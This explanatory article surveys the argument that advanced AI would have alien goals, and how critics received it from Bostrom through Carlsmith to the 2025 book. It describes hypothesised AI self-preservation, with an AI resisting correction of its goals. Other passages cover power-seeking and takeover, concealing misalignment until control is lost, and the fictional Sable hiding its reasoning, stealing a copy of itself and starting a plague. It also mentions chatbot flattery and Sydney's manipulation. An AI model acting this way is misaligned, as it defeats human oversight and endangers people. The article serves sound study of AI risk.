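# How critics have judged the argument that advanced AI would have goals alien to human values

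## What is the argument that advanced AI would have alien goals?

Writers on AI risk use the word superintelligence for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Since the 2000s, some of them have argued that such a system would by default pursue goals with little connection to anything people value, and that humanity would probably die out as a result. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

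According to a profile by the Future of Life Institute (2015), Yudkowsky and MIRI's other founders at first wanted to speed up AI, but he changed course when he concluded that getting a machine to share human values would be very hard, even compared with making it intelligent. By 2008 he was writing about why people misjudge what such a machine would want. He gave the example of pulp magazine covers that show a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, when it depends on how human minds respond to her. In the same year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably share certain "basic drives", whatever their purpose, unless someone took steps to counteract those drives.

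In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quoted the insect example, credited Omohundro, and named the two ideas the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, as they are still known. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, for the claim that most goals would put an agent at odds with human interests and give it reasons to deceive its operators. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). Their thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

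In 2012, Bostrom wrote about designers who engineer a machine's goal system, and thought that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares instead emphasized systems whose goals nobody engineers.

### The six steps

Put together from these writings, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI that can carry out long and difficult tasks will have goals.
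2. Its intelligence does not settle what those goals are.
3. Goals that leave room for human flourishing are a small target among all the possible ones.
4. Current training methods aim badly.
5. Most goals give an agent reasons to seek power and resources.
6. People are then in the way.

Step 1 is a claim about behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that when Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers toward some outcome and adapts to obstacles. Whether it feels anything is a separate matter. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this thin sense, and *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's case, uses it as a model because it never goes easy, whatever its opponent does, but changes its plans as soon as something blocks them.

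On a long task in a large and surprising world, the original plan will fail several times. To finish, any AI needs both skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep returning to the objective, and MIRI holds that this combination is essentially what goal-oriented behaviour is. Companies want AI that finishes long tasks, so they will train for it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to diseases. They grant that simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's, but curing ageing seems to them to require something dogged and strategic. The goal that makes a system dogged need not be the one its trainers had in mind. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an earlier post by Soares, argues that an AI can want things in a way that serves a training target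 without wanting the target itself.

Step 2 depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. For someone who learns carpentry only because she needs a table, learning carpentry is an instrumental goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on which final goals it could have. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

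The natural reply is that a clever enough mind would see what is good and therefore come to want it. This reply fails if David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, though. He points out that beliefs about the good might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a stronger standing desire, or that a mind might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that a man who had it could still be an excellent planner.

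Yudkowsky and Soares argue by construction in *Orthogonality*, starting with a mind that can work out how to make tiny titanium cubes and would do so for a large enough payment. Another possible mind has the same calculations wired directly to its actions, so it makes the cubes without being paid. This second mind could do very well on an ethics exam, but its answers would not affect what it did.

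Nothing so far establishes which goals an AI will actually have, which is the question step 3 addresses. Defenders of the argument think human values came from the peculiar history of one species. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intelligent birds that feel it deeply correct for a nest to hold a prime number of stones. A mind with origins unlike ours would have no more reason to share our values than we have to share the birds'. The defenders conclude that few of the goals a mind could have would leave people alive and well, and fewer still if Yudkowsky is right that a future missing even one component of human value could lose nearly all its worth. They admit that they cannot predict what an AI would want, but they are confident that it would not be one of those few goals, just as someone with a lottery ticket can be almost sure it will lose without knowing which number will win.

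### "Grown, not crafted"

Step 4, the claim that current training aims badly, depends on how companies make modern AI.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a set of mathematics lessons for a general audience, compares training to tuning the dials on a big machine. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Engineers supply a cost function, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. The training program calculates which way a tiny change to each weight would lower that score, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. This is called gradient descent. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the score, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of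 the step.

In *A Full Description of an LLM*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, which Meta has published. It was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training took about 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Nobody tells the network what any word means. Each token corresponds to a list of 16,384 numbers, which gradient descent found and nobody can read.

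That is what the authors mean when they call AI "grown, not crafted". *Why does gradient descent matter?* acknowledges that engineers write readable code, but that code is the machinery that tunes the numbers. Engineers know a good deal about this process but very little about the AI it produces.

A company can score what an AI system does, but it can't write a goal into the system or check which goal is there. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of picking the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into it. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic problem and thinks developers are nowhere near solving it. Several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, and then the scores don't lead gradient descent to favour the intended one. Defenders' favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected humans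 for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. Later training, in which a model learns to give answers that people would rate highly, does not solve this problem. MIRI compares it to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns to connect certain acts with certain results but doesn't come to share your wish to live.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues on its website that a system that learns from human writing would not end up with a human sort of mind, because predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them.

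### Why the defenders expect conflict

Step 5 gives the reason to think that an AI with odd goals would not keep to itself, and so might be harmful. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because some things help with almost any goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring more resources. For example, an agent that wants cubes will expect fewer cubes if someone changes its goals, so it has a reason to prevent the change, and its makers may be unable to correct it later. Even an agent with only local concerns would have a reason to acquire more resources. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the reachable universe to build defences and computers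 for planning.

Bostrom's claim that advanced AI would tend to seek resources is more qualified than his readers sometimes remember. He thinks an agent has the strongest reason to acquire resources when it has no serious rivals and its technology makes expansion easy. When other agents have similar power, he writes, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways not yet fully understood. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it.

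Step 6 follows if the agent is powerful enough. MIRI describes three ways such an AI could harm people. It could take the air, water, food and sunlight they need to live, because that matter and energy has other uses. It could remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Even if it had nothing to fear from them, it could ruin the planet as a side effect, through the waste heat of very fast construction. The AI would not need to hate people to do any of this, just as builders don't need to hate the crabgrass they clear from a site.

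MIRI disputes the suggestion that an AI might keep people around as trading partners, pointing out that humans stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. *Resources for Chapter 5* argues more generally that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. The second claim matters because an AI that cared a little, and had a universe of resources, might leave people a small share.

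### How the steps depend on one another

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book to test a method of checking whether decision-makers understand the arguments presented to them. They interpret the book's argument as four claims, all of which have to hold. The right-hand column shows where the six steps fit.

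| Claim | What it contains | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier stops current techniques short of superintelligence | None |
| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect trained goals; instrumental convergence leads to power-seeking; nothing protects human survival by default, so indifference is enough to kill | 1 to 6 |
| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and evades containment | None |
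| Irreversible | Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, and the AI conceals its misalignment until control is gone | None |

Only one of the four claims, then, is about whether AI would have alien goals. A reader can accept that claim and still expect humanity to survive, for instance because oversight would hold. Doubts about whether current techniques can reach superintelligence have no bearing on what a superintelligence would want.

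The steps within that claim also depend on each other. Instrumental convergence applies even to an AI with excellent goals, since it could do more good with more resources, so step 5 is alarming only if training has already failed to instill good goals. Without step 4, orthogonality leaves open the possibility that developers choose good goals and install them.

Because all four claims must hold, their probabilities multiply. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive near-term policy response, at upward of 90%. If this were the only route to extinction, each of the four claims would need a probability of about 97% on average, given the ones before it (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90). If each were 80% likely, the product would be 41%. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's policy proposal, an international treaty against building superintelligence, requires two more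 claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. They also point out the framing's assumption that developers will keep using today's training practices.

### Possible, likely, nearly certain

Reviews of the argument often run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that alien goals are possible, which is all that the orthogonality thesis asserts. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist, and does not imply that any of them would be easy to build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a space of designs that contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that the thesis has no bearing on which goals are hard to instil. It is meant to answer people who feel that a brilliant machine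 would find a goal like making cubes stupid and give it up.

Moving from "possible" to "likely" requires a claim about how AIs come into being, which steps 3 and 4 together supply. Developers do not draw a goal at random from the space of all goals, so the small size of the target does not establish a probability without an account of how training selects goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates slide from the possibility claim to the stronger ones and so overstate the chance of hostile AI.

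In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat misalignment as nearly certain, writing that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". To defend that claim, they have to argue more than that training is imprecise. They have to argue that practically any training procedure now available would fail to align the AI with human values, and that developers would not notice and correct the failure in time.

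### Alien goals and ordinary misalignment

Misalignment is any mismatch, however small, between an AI's goals and those its makers intended. Alien goals are final goals that have little to do with what humans value. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* describes the preferences of Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, as both weird, meaning not very human-like, and unintended. Preferences can have either property without the other.

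An AI can be misaligned without having alien goals. If a company wants an honest assistant but gets one that flatters users because it values approval for its own sake, the assistant is misaligned, yet wanting approval is a very human goal. MIRI names flattery as a predictable result of training on human ratings. An AI that picked up personal ambition from its training text would also be misaligned, perhaps dangerously, but its ambition would be familiar from human history. Alien goals can also be intended, as they would be if someone deliberately built a machine to care only about the digits of pi.

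An AI doing something its developers did not want is therefore evidence of misalignment, but it takes further argument to make it evidence of alien goals. Defenders have a reason to care less about this difference than their critics might. If even slightly wrong values would make the future lose nearly everything of worth, the outcome would be about as bad as with alien values.

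## How have reviewers judged the argument since 2014?

Critics have assessed the argument mainly in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. Few denied that a powerful AI could have bad goals. Many more doubted that training would produce such goals as reliably as the argument's defenders expect, or that an AI with bad goals could defeat everyone who opposed it.

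### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Some reviewers simply admired Bostrom's book. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised his erudition and concluded that people should be very careful about the kind of intelligent machine they build. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more critical. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he called the chapters on possible routes to superintelligence the best survey he had seen, but he found serious flaws in the much longer part on dangers and strategies. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published his review in 2015.

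Most of Davis's objections concern an AI's power rather than its goals. He thought Bostrom's argument relied heavily on treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. He pointed out that animal brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without giving animals anything like human power. A superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no mastery over them. He also gave little weight to speed, since a slower machine can do whatever a faster one does if its users are willing to wait.

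MIRI replied at length in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is exactly the worry. An AI that did scientific thinking a million times faster than a person would get through about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. This is a good reply to Davis's remark about waiting, but MIRI conceded that fast thinking may not much shorten physical work, such as building a new particle accelerator that a discovery requires. MIRI also noted that Bostrom had offered the single quantity only as a simplification.

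Davis's remaining objection is to step 4, the claim that current methods are poor at giving an AI the goals its builders intend. Bostrom assumed that researchers would solve computer vision and many other problems on the way to superintelligence, yet he thought that instilling ethics would be extremely hard. Understanding ordinary human ethics seemed to Davis one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a superintelligence would need this understanding anyway, because nobody can manipulate people well without knowing what they consider moral. He could not see the technical difficulty in getting an AI to follow human morality once it understood it. He proposed that the builders choose some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't tamper with their opinions, and tell it to do nothing that those people would have seriously disapproved of.

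MIRI answered that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It added that ethics might lag behind vision because researchers can easily check whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles but disagree about ethical questions, and because a system with bad ethics need not be less capable. Davis has turned out to be right about understanding, since language models now discuss moral questions fluently. But his method works only with an AI that already follows instructions in earnest, and the dispute is about whether training can produce one.

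As a precaution, he wanted an off switch that the machine could not reach, perhaps wired to a small grenade. He also did not object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected step 1 of the argument, the claim that a capable AI will have goals. He was best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols he does not understand. The New York Review of Books published his review of Bostrom in October 2014. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his verdict that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle concluded that people need not fear computers that set out on their own to destroy them, as The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat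 of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also reports. He anticipated the objection that dangerous behaviour alone would be a threat. He granted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess, but he held that a malicious motive must be real to threaten anyone, and that only a conscious being can have one.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that Searle scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas, and the complaint seems fair. The argument's defenders use "want" only in the thin sense in which a chess program wants to win, and they do not predict malice. Searle concedes that a machine with no real desires can beat people at chess. That concession is enough for the defenders' argument, because such a machine might also beat people in a contest for resources. Searle's objection was still being raised in 2022, when Forumite, in *Searle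 vs Bostrom*, asked whether Bostrom had ever answered it and pointed out that if Searle was right, many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) were wasting a lot of time on AI.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall challenged a part of Bostrom's case that lies outside the six steps. He argued that an AI could not make itself drastically better at prediction just by rewriting its own software, because prediction also depends on data and hardware, and he rejected the doomsday scenario on that ground. An AI with this limitation could still have alien goals, but people would have more time to notice them.

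### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He stated the argument so that readers could dispute it one premise at a time. He also tried not to rely on several features of earlier versions that critics had objected to, including expected utility maximisers, a single AI that comes to dominate the world, and a sudden jump in capability.

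Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

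1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
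5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

The product gives his first overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

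His third premise is the closest to step 4, and he gave it less than even odds. He thought it would be very difficult to build a useful APS system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a company only needs a system that does not seek power in the situations it will actually meet. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to produce such a system. Testing would also expose many failures before release, unless the system hid them.

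These premises do not require the goals to be alien. A system that wanted money or approval would satisfy them as well as one that wanted titanium cubes, provided it sought power in ways its makers had not intended. The system's goals matter mainly at premise 6, where Carlsmith considers whether AIs that took over might create a good future anyway. He mentions several reasons for optimism, such as that the AIs might be happy or partly share human aims, but he remained nearly certain that they would not create a good future.

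Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve who agreed to publish their comments, including academic philosophers, AI researchers and Soares. Later, the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their combined estimates. All figures below are percentages, and the numbered columns correspond to the premises.

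| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, first estimate | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
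| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
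| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares used three premises instead of six, so his last figure covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. His total is nearly four million times Thorstad's. The median of the twelve individual reviewers is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's first figure, but their estimates vary so widely that the median is not very informative.

Several of the low totals depend partly on long timelines, which look much less plausible now than when the reviewers wrote. But timelines explain only part of the disagreement. Setting premise 1 to 100% and keeping everything else the same raises Wallace's total from 2% to 17%, but Aschenbrenner's only to about 2% and Garfinkel's to 1.4%.

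Several reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith about what the systems would be like. Garfinkel doubted the instrumental convergence thesis as Carlsmith stated it, distrusted the comparison with human evolution, and thought it might be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Wallace suspected that building an APS system would require learning how to give it goals, so the two problems would largely be solved together. Levinstein pointed out that humans are not especially power-hungry. Aschenbrenner came closest to denying that the goals would be alien. He thought that any systems people failed to correct would probably have only slightly wrong values, perhaps even better ones than ours, so he gave premise 6 a probability of only 50%. In his review of the 2025 book, the economist Robin Hanson also questioned how much people should fear a change of values in their successors.

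The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, at 58% against his 40%, but gave only 5% to the premise that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Their overall estimate was still lower than his. Carlsmith changed his mind only a little in response, because he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would arrive at lower estimates and he found few persuasive arguments in the written reviews.

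Soares and Kokotajlo objected to splitting the argument into premises and multiplying their probabilities. People rarely give any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises tends to lower the total. When judging later premises, they may also not fully assume that the earlier ones are true. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Lifland added that the report covers how a catastrophe could come about, but could equally have covered what would have to go right for humanity to reach safety. Carlsmith accepted that the format can bias the estimate, but replied that some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and that a short argument can hide conditions just as a long one can exaggerate them.

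Carlsmith's premises stayed in use longer than his numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises the evidence under closely related claims. It also adds a claim that Carlsmith had not listed separately, that some systems will know they are AIs and know whether they are in training or in use.

### Reception of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* best-seller list and divided reviewers. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, and David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* took its case very seriously. Steven Levy in *Wired* and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The Times Literary Supplement* were respectful but unconvinced. Jacob Aron in *New Scientist*, Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* and Stephen Marche in *The New York Times* rejected it.

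Reviewers who follow AI safety closely were divided too. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers. The philosopher William MacAskill posted a short critical review. Transformer (*Book Review*), Clara Collier (*More Was Possible*) and Jakub Kraus (*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025) published longer assessments.

| Reviewer | Verdict | What the reviewer disputes |
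|---|---|---|
| Whipple | Credible and disturbing; hopes it is wrong | No particular step |
| Shariatmadari | Clear, and anyone who cares about the future should read it | No particular step, though he finds the conclusion hard to swallow |
| Mowshowitz | Right, with "probably" added before "dies" | The certainty |
| Alexander | A good introduction; puts his own estimate of doom below 25% | That one AI would suddenly go from safe to dangerous |
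| Transformer | Intuitive argument, badly presented | Step 6, from different goals to extermination |
| Levy | Too bizarre to be true, but perhaps not wrong | The takeover scenarios and the proposed remedies |
| Kraus | Unproven | Step 4, the success of a takeover, and a sharp break between safe and dangerous AI |
| Marcus | Thoughtful but deeply flawed | How great the danger is |
| MacAskill | Disappointing | The evolution analogy, a jump in progress, and treating any misalignment as catastrophic |
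| Collier | Less coherent than the authors' older writing | How the authors use evidence for step 4, and a jump in progress |
| Aron | Readable but fatally flawed | The priority of this risk over problems such as climate change |
| Becker | Earnest but wrong | The scientific evidence for the whole case |
| Marche | Compared it to a Scientology manual | No particular step |

Most press reviewers judged the argument by how believable its conclusion sounds, which is a poor guide to whether any given step holds. Specialists usually named the specific step they were judging.

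Transformer accepted that companies can't reliably control the goals of their systems, and that those goals would therefore probably differ from ours. It objected that Yudkowsky and Soares did not adequately explain why different goals must end in extermination. Humans, the review argued, have not wiped out monkeys, even though doing so might serve human aims better. A reader replied below the review that more than half of primate species are endangered because people wanted the timber and farmland. That reply is fair, but monkeys still exist, partly because some people care about them a little, so the comparison doesn't settle how much an AI would have to care about humans to spare them.

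Kraus found the case ingenious but thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what would happen before anyone built it. The book compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small errors can be disastrous. Kraus replied that analogies can also make the danger look smaller, since nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thought that AI systems might become good enough to help with alignment research before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope because they think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too clever to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

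Kraus treated the takeover by the book's fictional AI, Sable, as a series of steps that someone could prevent. Sable hides its reasoning in a language nobody can read, steals a copy of itself and starts a plague with the help of biological laboratories. Closer monitoring and better security would make each step harder. He also doubted that society would stay so passive. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard mathematical problem, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. His objection is to the Overpowers claim and does not address what Sable would want.

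### Collier's objection

Collier criticises the argument, though she agrees with its defenders that advanced AI might take over the world. She summarises the story that Yudkowsky and his colleagues told between about 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI improves itself faster and faster until it surpasses humanity, the process distorts whatever values its makers gave it, and the resulting mind would rather use our atoms for something else. She finds much the same story in the first two-thirds of the 2025 book.

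The technology had changed in the meantime. Yudkowsky's early posts describe AI that programmers write by hand, while the 2025 book is about neural networks. He was sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that AI will have strange goals because companies grow it and cannot write goals into it. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write the goals in, but he still expected strange goals because he thought self-improvement would change them.

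According to Collier, Soares still believed the older argument in 2022. She asks why the authors spend a chapter on how companies build today's systems, since that hardly matters if the older argument works. If the older argument fails, the newer one has to support the conclusion alone.

Collier also thinks that growing an AI might make its goals less alien, because companies train their models on human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When the models misbehave, their motives have tended to be familiar. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps them using the product. The book's example of alien behaviour is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a rage when it failed. Collier points out that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is a recognisably human way to behave.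 The companies had also largely fixed the problem. In 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was very rare.

The authors could answer that such fixes won't work on far more capable systems, and Collier agrees that they might not. But she objects to their using the faults of current models as evidence while leaving out the repairs. She argues that the book's larger case has the same problem. It has to discuss present AI, because the best reason to expect superintelligence is that present AI is already impressive and keeps improving. Yet when researchers propose to learn about alignment from present AI, the authors reply that superintelligence will be too different. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". This is a complaint about how they choose evidence, which is not quite the same as the charge that no evidence could count against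 them.

A conclusion can still be right after its premises change. Hand-written and trained AI might both end up with alien goals, for different reasons. Collier expects defenders to reply that the important facts hold for capable minds of any design. Even so, learning that AI would be trained on human writing should have raised or lowered the confidence of anyone who had expected programmers to write it by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how much it changed theirs.

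Other critics had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint, that the case for AI risk kept shifting. Carlsmith mentions three of them and answers that, for him at least, the basic idea has stayed constant. The idea is that very capable agents with bad objectives would have reasons to take power from humans. Stated that generally, the argument doesn't depend on the technology, but it leaves open whether the objectives will be bad.

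### Does the argument depend on a sudden jump?

In the older version of the story, AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly. Collier thinks the 2025 book still depends on this idea, although its introduction gives it only two sentences. According to the book, humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and people rarely solve hard technical problems when they can't learn from failure. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, researchers get many attempts on weaker systems first. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it spent years in between. Davis had already questioned that comparison in his review of Bostrom.

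Yudkowsky responded to a draft of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Carlsmith's report gives the best support for his side. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often run together:

- progress that is fast in calendar time;
- progress that is faster than past trends would predict;
- progress that puts one group far ahead of everyone else;
- a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research;
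- a single system that repeatedly improves itself.

He thinks serious danger could arise without any of them. Gradual progress would probably produce warnings, but people might fix the visible behaviour and miss the cause. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can catch. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people can detect, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Some companies might also go ahead despite the warnings, as countries kept burning coal and oil long after scientists had explained the greenhouse effect.

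So the danger does not require a jump in capability, but near-certainty about it is harder to justify without one. Carlsmith, who did not assume a jump, put the risk at about 5%, and later at more than 10%, partly because he could also imagine people correcting the problem in time. Countries have cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, for example, and ethical objections have kept scientists from cloning humans. Defenders who put the risk at 90% or more need a reason, such as a jump, to think that what people learn from weaker systems won't help with stronger ones.

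Kraus reports a different argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make in the book's online supplement. They argue that the regime in which an AI is weak enough to test safely differs from the one in which it could kill everyone. They compare relying on the earlier tests to trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two regimes.

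Defenders of the argument can explain how an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities rose smoothly. An AI with bad goals might behave well only because it would lose an open conflict. A small gain in strength could then make it the likely winner, giving it a reason to act that its predecessors lacked. Carlsmith similarly notes that misaligned systems might cooperate for a long time after deployment, until circumstances change. But this scenario assumes an AI that already has bad goals and hides them successfully, so it can't be used to show that training will produce one. Researchers could also look for such goals in weaker systems, which might have them and hide them less well.

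Alexander thinks the jump in capability is the main point on which the defenders disagree with other people who worry about AI. In the Sable story, a new technique lets an AI become much more capable by running on more chips at once. He objected that this invented technique conveniently produces every difference between what Yudkowsky and Soares expect and the more moderate view, in which several competing AIs improve over years. He wrote that they should either defend the technique as likely or leave it out of the story. Mowshowitz replied that early versions of such techniques were already appearing in real products. He added that the runaway growth in the story comes only after humans have lost control, so it can't be what defeats them, but he granted that the story needs one AI to get well ahead of its rivals.

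### From forums to philosophy journals

Much of this debate took place on blogs and forums, but Bostrom's 2012 paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* and Davis's review in *Artificial Intelligence*. After about 2022, academic philosophers began to examine individual premises in their own journals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon asked in *Ratio* whether the argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Adam Bales examined in *Philosophical Studies* whether advanced AI would have to be an expected utility maximiser.

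Carlsmith's reviewers were part of this change. Thorstad had asked in his review for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he, Tarsney and J. Dmitri Gallow have since worked on that question formally. Journal articles suit this work because a philosopher can examine at length whether most goals favour power-seeking without taking a view on when AI will arrive or who would win a war against it.

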